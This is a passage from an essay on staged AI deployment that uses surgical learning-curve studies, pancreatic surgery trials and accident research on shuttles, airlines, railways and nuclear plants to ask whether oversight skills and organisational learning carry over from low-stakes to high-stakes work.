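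Staff would probably learn more during the low-stakes period from examining a few dozen well-chosen outputs properly, and finding out afterwards what they had missed, than from skimming thousands in an attempt to check everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people with a background in psychology or computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI system was strong or weak, or to concentrate on borderline grades.

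## What surgical records show

In the monitoring experiments, low stakes gave people a reason to check less. Surgeons rarely have that reason, because even a routine operation can injure or kill. Hospitals also record how surgeons perform as they learn a new operation and move on to harder patients. These records are the richest evidence on how skills transfer from easier cases to harder ones when lives are at stake.

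Most of this evidence is about surgeons moving to more difficult operations. A surgeon who moves from slim to obese patients takes on harder operations, but the stakes were already high. A few programmes have moved surgeons to more dangerous operations, and a Dutch programme in pancreatic surgery comes closest to a staged deployment.

### Operating time and the cumulative sum chart

Researchers usually judge surgical learning by how long an operation takes. *Learning Curve for Robotic Colorectal Surgery* (Wong, Teo and Ngu, 2024) reviewed 23 studies of robotic bowel surgery, in which the surgeon sits at a console and controls instruments on mechanical arms. All 23 measured time, but only three also used a score that combined several outcomes. Time can be measured in every operation, while serious complications are so rare that researchers need many patients to see a trend. But Wong and colleagues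 point out that a surgeon who gets faster has failed if patients do worse as a result.

Researchers usually analyse operating times with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. They calculate the average time for the whole series, then keep a running total of how far each operation was above or below it. Here is an example with an invented surgeon who gets ten minutes faster with each operation.

| Operation | Minutes | Difference from the average of 85 | Running total |
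|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | +25 | 25 |
| 2 | 100 | +15 | 40 |
| 3 | 90 | +5 | 45 |
| 4 | 80 | −5 | 40 |
| 5 | 70 | −15 | 25 |
| 6 | 60 | −25 | 0 |

The total rises while operations are slower than average and falls once they are faster. Researchers often interpret the peak, here at the third operation, as the point where the surgeon became proficient.

However, the position of the peak depends on how many operations are counted. If this surgeon does 14 more operations of 60 minutes each, the average drops to 67.5 minutes and the peak moves to the fifth operation, even though the first six times are unchanged. In *CUSUM learning curves*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2023), who work for the surgical robot maker Intuitive Surgical, charted surgeons' first 50 and first 100 operations separately to demonstrate the method's limits. In *Comment on the CUSUM surgical learning curve analysis in Dimitrovska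 et al*, Rakovich, Woodall and Steiner (2022) criticised a lung surgery study for dividing such a chart into phases of learning, competence and experience, because people easily read too much into the chart's shape.

Yang (2026), in *Learning Curve Analysis of Laparoscopic Intracorporeal Sac Transection and Purse-String Suture*, charted one surgeon's 469 keyhole hernia repairs in children and concluded that the surgeon became proficient after 233. But if a surgeon improves at a steady rate, operating times cross their average halfway through the series, however long it is. Operation 233 is almost exactly halfway through 469, so the figure may reflect the length of the series more than the time it takes to learn the operation.

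A peak also shows only that a surgeon has improved on her own average. She could level off at a poor standard.

### Faster before safer

Some researchers chart complications instead, and adjust for each patient's risk. If a patient's age and health imply a 20% risk of a serious complication, a complication adds 0.8 to the running total and an operation without one subtracts 0.2. The total falls when a surgeon's patients have fewer complications than their age and health would predict.

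*Learning curve stratified outcomes after robotic pancreatoduodenectomy* (Jones, Zwart and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to data from 2,186 patients at 18 hospitals in Europe, Asia and South America. Pancreatoduodenectomy is one of the hardest operations in abdominal surgery. The surgeon removes the head of the pancreas with part of the bowel and bile duct, then reconnects what remains. Each hospital had a single team, so the researchers could count each team's operations from its first.

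| Operations the team had done | Median operating time | Serious complications | Deaths within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 29 | 432 minutes | 24.7% | 3.1% |
| 30 to 89 | 390 minutes | 23.4% | 3.5% |
| 90 or more | 300 minutes | 12.3% | 2.1% |

After about 30 operations, the teams were 42 minutes faster but hardly any safer. Serious complications halved only after about 90 operations, and the differences in deaths could be due to chance. Only five of the 18 hospitals had done 90 operations, so some of the later improvement may reflect differences between those five and the others.

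Other research suggests that safety takes longer to learn than speed. *Systematic review of learning curves in robot‐assisted surgery* covered eight studies that reported whether surgeons had got past the learning curve for complications. In five of them, at least one surgeon had not done so by the end. Most of these studies were large, with 132 to 404 patients. How long learning appears to take can also depend on which outcome researchers choose. In the series of robotic bowel operations that *Limitations of procedural learning curves* examined, the curve for complications turned down after about 55 operations and the curve for blood loss after about 80, while the curve for length of hospital stay was still rising at the end.

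Organisations that supervise AI face the same temptation to measure speed because it is easier to see than missed errors.

### Favourable patients first

Surgeons learning a new technique tend to start with patients who are young and slim and have had no earlier operation in the same area. This protects patients, but it makes the learning curve hard to interpret, because the mix of patients changes as the surgeon gains experience.

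Surgeons' performance often dips after initially improving. Wong and Crowe (2022), in *Factors affecting the learning curve in robotic colorectal surgery*, attribute this mainly to surgeons taking on harder cases once they have mastered simpler ones, though they also mention overconfidence. In one series they describe, 3% of the first 35 patients had received chemotherapy and radiation before surgery, compared with 33% of the next 162. The share of low rectal cancers, which are harder to reach, rose from 46% to 64%. The surgeon spent less time at the console in the later operations, but the patients stayed in hospital longer, so someone judging by hospital stays alone might have concluded that the surgeon was getting worse.

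Easy patients can also make a surgeon look skilled too soon. In *Surgeon experience and patient selection influence the learning curve* (2025), Rodrigues-Gonçalves, Verdaguer-Tremolosa and colleagues followed three surgeons in Barcelona as they took up robotic hernia repair. The least experienced surgeon seemed to level off early, but operating times jumped when harder patients arrived, so the researchers attributed the plateau to the selection of easier patients. In this surgeon's last phase, 82% of patients had had earlier abdominal surgery, compared with 21% to 29% in the previous phases. Operating times still fell, which is much better evidence of skill than the early plateau.

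The best evidence of learning comes from surgeons who improve while their cases get harder. In a series of 62 robotic bowel operations by Shaw and colleagues, the share of patients in the most complex category rose from 10% in the earlier operations to 34% in the later ones, but the complication rate still fell from 27% to 6.3%. These percentages imply about eight patients in the earlier group and two in the later one, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

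For AI oversight, this means a manager needs a record of how hard each case was. Without one, she can't tell whether a team that does worse in its first month of high-stakes work has learned nothing or is handling harder cases. She also can't tell whether a team with a steady record on easy cases is ready for high-stakes work.

### What carries over from one operation to another

Experience with one surgical technique seems to help with the next. Wong and colleagues describe a Chinese study by Shu and colleagues of surgeons who had completed a structured course in robotic bowel surgery. In the surgeons' first 15 robotic operations, 2.7% of patients had complications during surgery if their surgeon had extensive keyhole experience, compared with 21.4% for the other surgeons. The rates of complications after surgery were 6.7% for the experienced group and 22.7% for the others, and the experienced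 group was 53 minutes faster on average.

Wong and colleagues describe the comparison group as having no keyhole experience, but *A systematic review of comprehensive Robotic-assisted surgical (RAS) curricula* reports that those surgeons had each done 50 to 100 keyhole operations before, against 300 to 500 for the experienced group. So the comparison is between surgeons with some keyhole experience and surgeons with much more. Each group had only five surgeons, and the experienced ones may have been better surgeons for other reasons, but the difference in results is large.

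Shu and colleagues thought that the experienced surgeons were better at recognising landmarks in the body and more used to working in a small space. Most of the injuries during early operations were to the bowel and blood vessels. The researchers attributed them to the robot's lack of a sense of touch, which meant surgeons had to learn to judge by eye how hard they were pulling. Surgeons could still use their knowledge of anatomy, but they had to learn how to use the new tool. Similarly, in the coding experiment, programming skill was a better predictor of who would catch the agent's errors than experience with AI agents was.

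The stakes were much the same before and after this change, since both groups switched from one way of operating on the bowel to another. Yang compared patients who differed in risk. Of the 469 children, 104 were infants at high risk because of their age or premature birth. Their operations took 16 minutes longer on average than the other children's, but the surgeon's times fell at the same rate for both.

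Yang takes this as reassurance that growing proficiency benefits the most vulnerable patients. That may be right, but the surgeon treated both groups throughout the series and could have learned to operate on fragile infants from those cases alone. A test of transfer would need a surgeon who began with only healthy children. The parallel lines also show only speed, and the hernia came back in just eight children, too few to show whether safety improved similarly in both groups.

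Records of heart surgery provide an estimate of how much related experience is worth. Kc and Staats (2012), in *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, followed 71 surgeons in Massachusetts for ten years, starting soon after a new form of bypass surgery appeared. In a conventional bypass, the team stops the heart and a machine pumps the blood, while in the new form the surgeon works on a beating heart, which takes more dexterity. The surgeons kept doing conventional bypasses and other heart operations, so Kc and Staats could compare the value of practice at the new operation with that of practice at related ones. They adjusted for the patients' health and for lasting differences between surgeons.

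Each additional beating-heart operation a surgeon performed was associated with about 0.4% lower odds that a later beating-heart patient would die, compared with about 0.1% for each additional heart operation of another kind. Over 87 operations, that amounts to 29% lower odds for beating-heart operations and about 8% for other heart operations. On these figures, a surgeon would need roughly 370 other heart operations to gain as much as from 87 beating-heart operations.

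So related experience helped, but only about a quarter as much as experience with the same operation. It could well help even less when someone moves from checking AI-drafted emails to checking AI decisions on benefits, because the two heart operations share the organ, the patients and many of the movements. Results also tended to be better when a surgeon's beating-heart operations varied somewhat than when they varied very little or a great deal. Beating-heart experience seemed to help only at the hospital where the surgeon had gained it, which suggests that part of the skill belonged to the team.

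### When the hospital is better, not the surgeon

Patients generally do better at hospitals that perform an operation often. *Assessing the hospital volume-outcome relationship in surgery* found a significant link in about 87% of the studies it reviewed. Practice at a particular operation is probably not the whole reason, because the number of lung operations a hospital does also seems to affect deaths after pancreatic surgery.

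*Does it matter what a hospital is "high volume" for?* (Urbach and Baxter, 2004) tested this with the records of 31,632 patients in Ontario who had one of five major operations. For each operation, it compared deaths at hospitals that did many of them with deaths at hospitals that did few, then repeated the comparison based on how many of each of the other four operations the hospitals did. These are the results for pancreatoduodenectomy.

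| Hospitals divided by how often they performed | Deaths at low-volume hospitals | Deaths at high-volume hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatoduodenectomy | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| Lung removal for cancer | 13.3% | 5.7% |
| Removal of the oesophagus | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| Repair of an aortic aneurysm | 11.1% | 8.0% |
| Bowel removal for cancer | 10.9% | 8.3% |

A hospital's volume of lung surgery predicted deaths after pancreatic surgery better than its volume of pancreatic surgery did. Only 66 pancreatic surgery patients died, so the exact ranking is unreliable, and some hospitals did high volumes of several operations. Still, practice at one operation doesn't easily explain the pattern. Urbach and Baxter suggest that hospitals that do a lot of complex surgery tend to have other advantages, such as full-time intensive care specialists and radiologists who can treat internal bleeding without another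 operation.

The Ontario results do not contradict the heart study, because the heart study followed the same surgeons as their experience grew, while the Ontario study compared hospitals. A surgeon's own practice can matter even if much of the difference between hospitals comes from what happens after a complication. The Ontario results are encouraging for organisations that oversee AI. If an organisation can quickly find the people a bad decision has harmed, and has staff who can put it right, that ability will help whichever AI system made the error. But the results also suggest that a good record may be due to the organisation rather than to its reviewers' experience.

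### Twenty operations on the pancreas

Dutch surgeons introduced keyhole surgery on the pancreas in stages. From 2014, they trained teams in all the country's pancreatic centres to remove the tail of the pancreas, which is simpler than removing the head because the surgeon has little to join back together. They then began a second programme for removing the head (pancreatoduodenectomy), with a detailed description of the technique, training videos and experts who attended operations. The second operation was both harder and more dangerous than the first, as later stages would be in a staged deployment of AI.

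In the first 114 keyhole operations, 4% of patients died of complications within 90 days, according to *Minimally invasive versus open pancreatoduodenectomy (LEOPARD-2)* (2018), the plan for the trial that followed. This early record looked acceptable, and the organisers decided it was time to compare the new method with open surgery, the established method, in which the surgeon makes a large cut.

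To take part, a surgeon had to have finished both training programmes and done at least 50 advanced keyhole operations and 50 pancreatoduodenectomies by any method, including at least 20 by keyhole. The surgeon's hospital had to do at least 20 pancreatoduodenectomies a year, at least ten of them by keyhole. The organisers considered surgeons to be past the learning curve for safety after 20 keyhole operations, citing a worldwide survey.

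The trial, LEOPARD-2, began in 2016 at four hospitals. Of the first 20 patients to have keyhole surgery, three died within 90 days, compared with none of the 20 who had open surgery. The safety board let the trial continue, but the next year it stopped the trial early, when complications had killed 5 of 50 patients after keyhole surgery and 1 of 49 after open surgery. Patients did not recover faster after keyhole surgery either, although faster recovery was the reason for trying it.

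The difference in deaths could be due to chance (p = 0.20). If the method made no difference, each of the six deaths was about equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The trial's estimate of the relative risk ranged from 0.59 to 40, so keyhole surgery might have been somewhat safer than open surgery or much more dangerous.

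Buanes (2019), in *The role of laparoscopic pancreaticoduodenectomy*, considers whether the surgeons had bad luck, but thinks the board was right to stop the trial. Most earlier reports of good results came from one or two exceptional surgeons, so they were weak evidence of what would happen when more hospitals took up the operation. He also cites a review of 41 videos of operations in the trial, 22% of which received a below-average score for technique. Surgeons needed more than 100 operations before their performance levelled off at keyhole removal of the oesophagus, and he thinks this pancreatic operation is probably harder. The robotic teams needed 90 operations before their complications fell, which also makes 20 look too low.

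The 4% death rate in the earlier training record came from four or five deaths among 114 patients, too few to rule out a true rate as high as 9% or 10%. The trial's 10% death rate was therefore at the edge of the range consistent with the training record, even if nothing had changed between the two periods.

LEOPARD-2 compared two ways of operating, both performed by trained surgeons. It had no group of untrained surgeons, who might have done much worse, so it can't show that the staged training failed to help. But it does raise doubt about whether the training was sufficient, and about an entry requirement based on number of cases.

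### A second trial with more experienced teams

*Minimally invasive versus open pancreatoduodenectomy for pancreatic and peri-ampullary neoplasm (DIPLOMA-2)* (de Graaf, Emmen and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan for a later European trial with much higher requirements. The trial also assigned two patients to minimally invasive surgery for each one assigned to open surgery, partly to keep the surgeons in practice during the trial.

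| | LEOPARD-2 | DIPLOMA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 4, in the Netherlands | 14, in Europe |
| Keyhole operations each surgeon needed beforehand | 20 | 60 |
| Keyhole operations the hospital needed each year | 10 | 30 |
| Use of robots in the keyhole group | None | 170 of 190 patients |
| Deaths within 90 days, keyhole | 10% (from complications) | 4.7% |
| Deaths within 90 days, open | 2% (from complications) | 2.0% |

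*Minimally Invasive versus Open Pancreatoduodenectomy for Resectable Neoplasms* reported the results in 2025. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines all of a patient's complications, the keyhole group averaged 33.4 and the open group 35.3. The researchers had decided in advance to call keyhole surgery "noninferior" if they could rule out a score more than 7.5 points worse, and they did. The keyhole group also had fewer wound infections and leaks from the pancreas.

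LEOPARD-2's surgeons may have had too little practice and DIPLOMA-2's enough, but several other things changed between the trials. Nearly all of DIPLOMA-2's keyhole patients had robotic surgery, which gives surgeons a three-dimensional view and instruments that bend like a wrist. DIPLOMA-2 accepted only patients with known or suspected tumours and excluded those with chronic pancreatitis, whereas LEOPARD-2 also took patients with benign disease. The hospitals were different, and several years had passed. The drop in keyhole deaths from 10% to 4.7% could also be due to chance, because only five keyhole patients died in LEOPARD-2 and about nine in DIPLOMA-2.

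DIPLOMA-2 also left open whether keyhole surgery causes more deaths. The death rate was again higher after keyhole surgery, at 2.4 times the rate after open surgery, with a plausible range from about half to 11 times. With 288 patients, the trial was large enough to show that complications overall were no worse, but far too small to show the same for deaths. Organisations that test AI oversight will have the same problem, because they will have plenty of data on ordinary errors long before they have enough on disasters.

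Together, the two trials suggest that the Dutch surgeons moved from supervised learning to their trial too early. They don't show how much practice would have been enough. To find out, a hospital would have to measure each surgeon's results instead of just requiring more operations.

### Harm that takes years to appear

The Dutch safety board could act within months because the deaths came soon after surgery. Norwegian surgeons had to wait longer to learn that a new operation for rectal cancer, transanal total mesorectal excision, was harming patients. The surgeon removes the cancer partly through the anus instead of entirely through the abdomen, which gives better access to tumours low in the pelvis.

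Seven Norwegian hospitals tried the operation from 2014, and 157 patients had it before the country halted its use. In a national audit published in 2020, Wasmuth and colleagues estimated that the cancer had come back in the pelvis within 2.4 years in 11.6% of patients, compared with 2.4% in the national cancer registry. Many of the recurrences were extensive or in several places.

Three of the hospitals gave up the technique after five operations between them, so the other four averaged 38 each. Wong and colleagues collect published estimates of the learning curve, which range from about 30 to 54 operations. Inexperience may explain part of the harm, but the technique itself may also have spread cancer cells. The comparison was not randomised, so it can't separate the two effects.

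A surgeon who did one of these operations a month would have done nearly 30 more in the 2.4 years after the first. If her early patients went home on time with no complications, she would have had good reason to think she was doing well. A hospital with 38 patients would have expected about one recurrence at the national rate and about four at the rate in the audit, and staff could easily have attributed the difference to bad luck. The registry made the pattern much clearer by giving the hospitals a common standard.

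AI errors in screening job applicants or assessing benefit claims could stay hidden for as long as the delay in Norway, and few of these uses have anything like a cancer registry. That delay was longer than a year, so an organisation that moves to higher stakes after a year of low-stakes experience may not yet know about the errors that take longest to surface.

### How operating differs from supervising

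Surgeons learn by doing the task themselves and practice the whole skill in every operation, while a reviewer may check 20 outputs without encountering a single error. Surgeons also see some of their mistakes at once, because a cut vessel bleeds, but a reviewer who passes a wrong output usually gets no sign of the mistake. Reviewers can also stop paying attention after 50 outputs that needed no correction, which surgeons can't do because they perform every operation themselves. Supervisors therefore probably learn more slowly per case than surgical learning curves suggest.

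Surgeons do something that resembles oversight when a keyhole operation goes badly and they decide whether to abandon it and open the patient up, which they call conversion. They have to notice that the method is failing, judge whether to continue, and step in before the patient is harmed. Surgeons converted 8.4% of keyhole operations in DIPLOMA-2 and 11% in the Dutch training period.

Conversions become rarer with experience. Among the robotic teams that Jones and colleagues studied, they fell from 6.0% in the first 29 operations to 2.7% after the 90th. Serious complications also fell, so the teams were probably running into less trouble. Without the figures on complications, the decline could have meant that surgeons had become too reluctant to convert. When people reviewing AI outputs intervene less often, the reason is just as unclear until someone checks the outputs they let through.

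Conversion also works only if the surgeon can finish the operation using the older method. LEOPARD-2 required at least five years of experience in open pancreatoduodenectomy, so its surgeons could fall back on open surgery. Wong and colleagues note that newer surgeons may start with robots before they have mastered open or keyhole surgery. Similarly, a benefits officer who has only ever reviewed AI decisions could stop the system when it went wrong, but she might not know how to decide the claims herself.

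## How organisations learn from small and large failures

The surgical records suggest that part of a surgeon's skill depends on the hospital. Advocates of starting with low-stakes AI similarly expect organisations to build up ways of reporting, investigating and stopping errors that remain in place when individual reviewers leave. This depends on organisations learning from errors that did little harm. Researchers have looked for such learning in rocket launches, airlines, railways and hospitals. Much of their evidence concerns stakes rather than difficulty, because the same fault can cause little harm one day and a disaster another.

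### Rocket launches

In 2002, insulating foam broke off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged one of its boosters. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate. In January 2003, foam hit the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

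In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) examined whether launch organisations in general respond this way. They used data on more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures, to estimate how an organisation's past successes and failures changed the odds that its next launch would fail. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail later than those that had not, while past successes hardly seemed to help.

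Knowledge from failures also seemed to last longer. After a year, organisations kept an estimated 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, they would have 70% and 4% left after three years. strategy+business reports that they were poor at learning from near misses and small failures. Desai advises managers to analyse small failures instead of waiting for major ones (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). The advice is sensible, but the study suggests that few launch organisations were following it.

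### Airlines and railways

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, asked whether the causes of past errors matter as well as their number. They studied 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. An accident kills or seriously injures someone or badly damages the aircraft, while an incident is a lesser event that affects or could affect safety. They sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, poor maintenance and birds, and compared each airline's rate of accidents and incidents with how varied its causes had been over the previous three years.

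The average rate was about 4.1 per 100,000 departures. The table shows how much lower the rate tended to be for an airline one standard deviation above average on each measure. The first figure is the researchers' estimate for a single past event multiplied by the standard deviation.

| What the airline had more of | Fewer later accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures |
|---|---|
| Past accidents and incidents (about five more) | 0.2 |
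| Different causes within each event | 0.9 |
| Different causes across all its events | 1.7 |

One airline executive gave the researchers an example of how variety might help. Within a year, a pilot took off without having the aircraft de-iced, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. Either event alone looked like carelessness, but together they led the airline to notice that its emphasis on leaving on time was making everyone hurry.

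An organisation may therefore learn more from a dozen AI errors with different causes than from hundreds of the same kind. Similarly, the Delft pilots coped better after practising varied failures. The airline estimates are less certain than they look because airlines with more events also tended to have more varied ones, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The largest airlines did not seem to benefit from variety in their own errors. They improved as the whole industry gained experience, but better technology and stricter rules could also explain that improvement.

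In their airline study, Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines with more varied accidents later had fewer accidents, and airlines with more varied incidents later had fewer incidents. They did not test whether varied incidents led to fewer accidents, which is the comparison that matters most for staged deployment. Airlines also did not reliably learn more from severe events. Those that flew few types of aircraft tended to have fewer events after severe ones, but those with mixed fleets tended to have more.

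Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, analysed the accident costs of large American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. The closer a railway's accident rate was to the level it aspired to, the more it benefited from its own experience and the less it benefited from other railways' experience. An organisation whose low-stakes AI is performing as expected may likewise pay little attention to failures elsewhere, including serious ones it has yet to face. The study measured the overall cost of accidents, so it can't show whether minor accidents taught railways to prevent severe ones.

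### Learning that appears in random data

All three of these studies may overstate how much organisations learn. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists them among studies that use similar statistical models, and shows that the usual model, which estimates how past successes and failures affect the next outcome, can find learning where there is none. In one simulated set of 1,000 random outcomes with a constant 1% chance of failure, each past failure appeared to cut the chance of another by about three percentage points.

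The model goes wrong because it compares only outcomes with the same number of past failures. Suppose an organisation succeeds 80 times, fails, succeeds 120 times and fails again. Each failure comes at the end of a run, after the most successes, so successes seem to make failure more likely. But the overall failure rate is not rising, so the model offsets this false effect by estimating that past failures make failure less likely. The result looks like an organisation that learns from failure and grows careless with success.

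This is a serious problem for the launch study, whose main finding has the same pattern and whose estimates of lasting knowledge come from the same kind of model. It is less serious for the airline study, which counted only the previous three years and whose main result concerns the variety of causes. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* doesn't re-analyse either study and only advises interpreting them with care.

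The researchers also applied a safer method to about 111,000 liver transplants in the United States. About 1.1% of patients died within a day. After such a death, the next patient was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die within a day, whereas quick learning by hospitals should have lowered that patient's risk. The estimate is imprecise, and two deaths close together may share a cause, such as a shortage of experienced staff. The method also covered only the next ten transplants, so it would miss a hospital that investigated a death for six months and then changed its procedures. Still, the result does not support the idea that organisations learn automatically from failures.

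### Why some hospitals learned faster

Organisations can also learn very different amounts from the same experience. Pisano, Bohmer and Edmondson (2001), in *Organizational Differences in Rates of Learning*, studied 660 patients at 16 hospitals that adopted a new, less invasive form of heart surgery. Every team had the same three-day training. The stakes were high throughout, so this comparison is about how organisations learn rather than moving from low stakes to high.

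One team was slower than average for its first seven operations, but by its 50th it needed about 132 minutes for a comparable operation, while the average hospital needed 220. At the 40th operation, the slowest hospital took more than two and a half hours longer than the fastest.

The fast team worked at a community hospital. According to INFORMS's *Teamwork Characterizes Surgical Teams That Are Faster Learners of New Procedures* (2001), the surgeon chose people who had worked well together and kept the trained team intact for its first 15 operations. The departments involved began cooperating before the first patient arrived, and the surgeon accepted advice from the rest of the team. This mattered because the new technique gave nurses and other staff larger roles than in conventional heart surgery.

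One of the slowest hospitals was a famous academic centre. It chose team members mainly by availability, and only three of the four core members who had attended the training were present for the first operation. The team did not meet beforehand to discuss cases, and its membership kept changing. The surgeon also avoided repetition, explaining, "I try to do something new on every case."

Variety helped in the airline study, but the airlines were looking for shared causes behind errors in familiar work, while the surgeon's team had not yet learned the basic procedure. An organisation new to AI oversight may likewise do better to settle on one way of checking before testing it on different errors.

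The researchers based these explanations on a comparison of hospitals whose results they already knew, and several other differences could have mattered. They also measured only time, which fell long before complications did among the robotic surgery teams. Even so, the study adds to the doubts that the first Dutch pancreatic trial raised about judging readiness by the number of cases. It also suggests that if a company replaces most of its reviewers when it moves an AI system to higher stakes, the new team may have to learn to work together just as errors become more serious.

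### When a near miss looks like a success

In a near miss, chance prevents a failure. An AI error in low-stakes work is slightly different, because the setting rather than luck keeps the harm small. If an AI system puts the wrong date in an office newsletter, nobody gets hurt, but the same mistake in a patient's record could delay treatment. After either a near miss or a low-stakes error, people see an error that did no harm, and they can take it as a warning or as reassurance.

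*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argued that managers tend to count near misses as successes. In one experiment, people supervised an imaginary Mars rover and decided whether to drive it when a severe sandstorm was likely. All knew that such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, and half also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed.

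*How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article by Dillon, Tinsley and Madsen, reports that about 75% of the people who knew about the earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

Both groups still put the risk of a storm wrecking the rover at 40%, but the people who knew about the near misses had become more willing to accept it. In signal detection terms, their threshold for stopping had risen, although their estimate of the danger had not changed. Surviving three storms could have been a reason to lower that estimate, because at 40% per storm the rover would survive all three only about 22% of the time. Nobody stood to lose a real rover, so the effect may be smaller where mistakes have consequences.

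In a later study, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people made riskier decisions when they interpreted near misses as disasters that did not occur, and less risky decisions when they interpreted them as disasters that almost happened (abstract quoted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). Someone writing an incident report on a wrong newsletter date could therefore describe both what the error did and what the same error would have done in a patient's record.

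Even careful investigators can disagree about what a single event means. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz examined how organisations learn from few past cases. They point out that when a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, the event is evidence of danger and also evidence that pilots can avoid it. Organisations can learn more from such an event by examining it in detail, from several points of view, and by imagining how it could have gone differently, but these methods can't guarantee the right lesson. People also need to agree on an interpretation before they can act together, and they may agree on a wrong one.

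### Challenger and the growth of tolerance

Repeated near misses can change what a whole organisation accepts. *The Challenger Launch Decision*, by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, traces how this happened at NASA before the shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers did not expect hot gas to damage the rings. Engineers found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, but approved further flights because they calculated that a ring could survive worse and that a second ring would back it up. As more damage appeared, they widened the range they considered acceptable.

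Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from what they expected as normal because nothing terrible follows. In her account, the engineers followed the rules. They analysed the damage, documented their reasoning and presented it at formal reviews, so NASA's safety routines helped to make the problem look acceptable.

Challenger's final flight was the 25th shuttle flight. After 24 successes, the formula for a method that has always worked so far gives about a 4% chance of failure on the next flight, even if it is just like the others, and this one was much colder. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and Challenger took off at about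 36°F.

The discussion of temperature that night covered only the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather. Engineers had examined boosters from 23 flights, and the rings in the joints at issue had been damaged on all four flights below 65°F but on only three of the 19 warmer ones. A log of AI errors has the same weakness if it leaves out correct outputs. Staff may see errors in both long and short documents, for example, and not realise that the AI makes them ten times as often in long ones.

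Other accounts put more weight on pressure and authority. The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised how NASA decided to launch, including how managers handled the engineers' objections. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a seal failure could cost lives, so not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. Vaughan's account can accommodate this, because engineers who had helped to justify earlier flights then had to argue against their own past conclusions. But her concept is easy to apply in hindsight, because complex machines run with some known faults and people rarely write histories of the faults that caused no trouble.

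These accounts suggest different remedies. If people had stopped seeing the danger, they needed fixed limits and outsiders to question them. If they saw it but lost the argument, they needed the authority to stop the launch. The evidence supports both explanations, so an organisation that oversees AI should want both remedies.

Organisations may not retain what they learn even from a disaster. The space shuttle Columbia broke up 17 years after Challenger. Research by Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, described in The Daily Texan's *Researchers study shuttle explosions to explain why organizations repeat mistakes* (2016), began from the observation that organisations repeat big mistakes. Madsen and Desai's *Change at Last, But When Does Change Last* (2024) likewise starts from the problem that organisations do not always retain what they learn from failures.

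### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry's worst accident followed a similar, low-stakes incident at another plant. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and they closed off the valve after about 20 minutes, so little harm resulted. In March 1979, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and operators there also cut back the cooling water. This reactor had been running at 97% power and the valve stayed open for more than two hours, so about half the core melted.

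Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the company that had designed both reactors wrote a memo warning that the same mistake could be far more serious under other conditions. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but the presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that no new instructions had followed. Someone had investigated the error and drawn the right conclusion, but the company did not pass the lesson on to the operators.

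After the accident, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experienced staff to inspect one another's plants and shares reports of what has gone wrong. Plants also made much more use of realistic simulators to train operators. Dahlin and Baum, in *My Accident or Yours*, list four ways organisations can learn from accidents: analysing their own, copying others' responses, adopting outside investigators' recommendations and following new regulations. The nuclear industry came to use all four, so a fault at one plant could lead to changes at the others. Power companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against them all.

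No American power reactor has melted down since. Such accidents were already rare, so this alone doesn't prove that the reforms worked, but the industry did fix the communication failure that had helped cause the accident.

The reforms did not end the normalisation of deviance. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Staff had seen deposits from the leak for years without finding out what was beneath them.

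### Routines to keep and habits to break

Reporting is the routine most likely to carry over to higher stakes, because the same form, database and meeting can serve many AI systems. But staff who readily report a wrong date in a newsletter may keep quiet about a wrong dose that could end their careers. According to *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, executives told the management researcher Amy Edmondson that perhaps 2% to 5% of failures in their organisations deserved blame, but that 70% to 90% received it. Before the stakes rise, organisations therefore need to protect people who report errors.

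Protecting people who speak to investigators can limit what others learn from a failure if the protection depends on secrecy. The Space Review reports that the US Air Force assured people they could speak honestly to launch investigators without fear of retribution, but closely restricted access to the findings. An organisation that oversees AI could keep the names of those involved confidential and circulate the technical findings widely.

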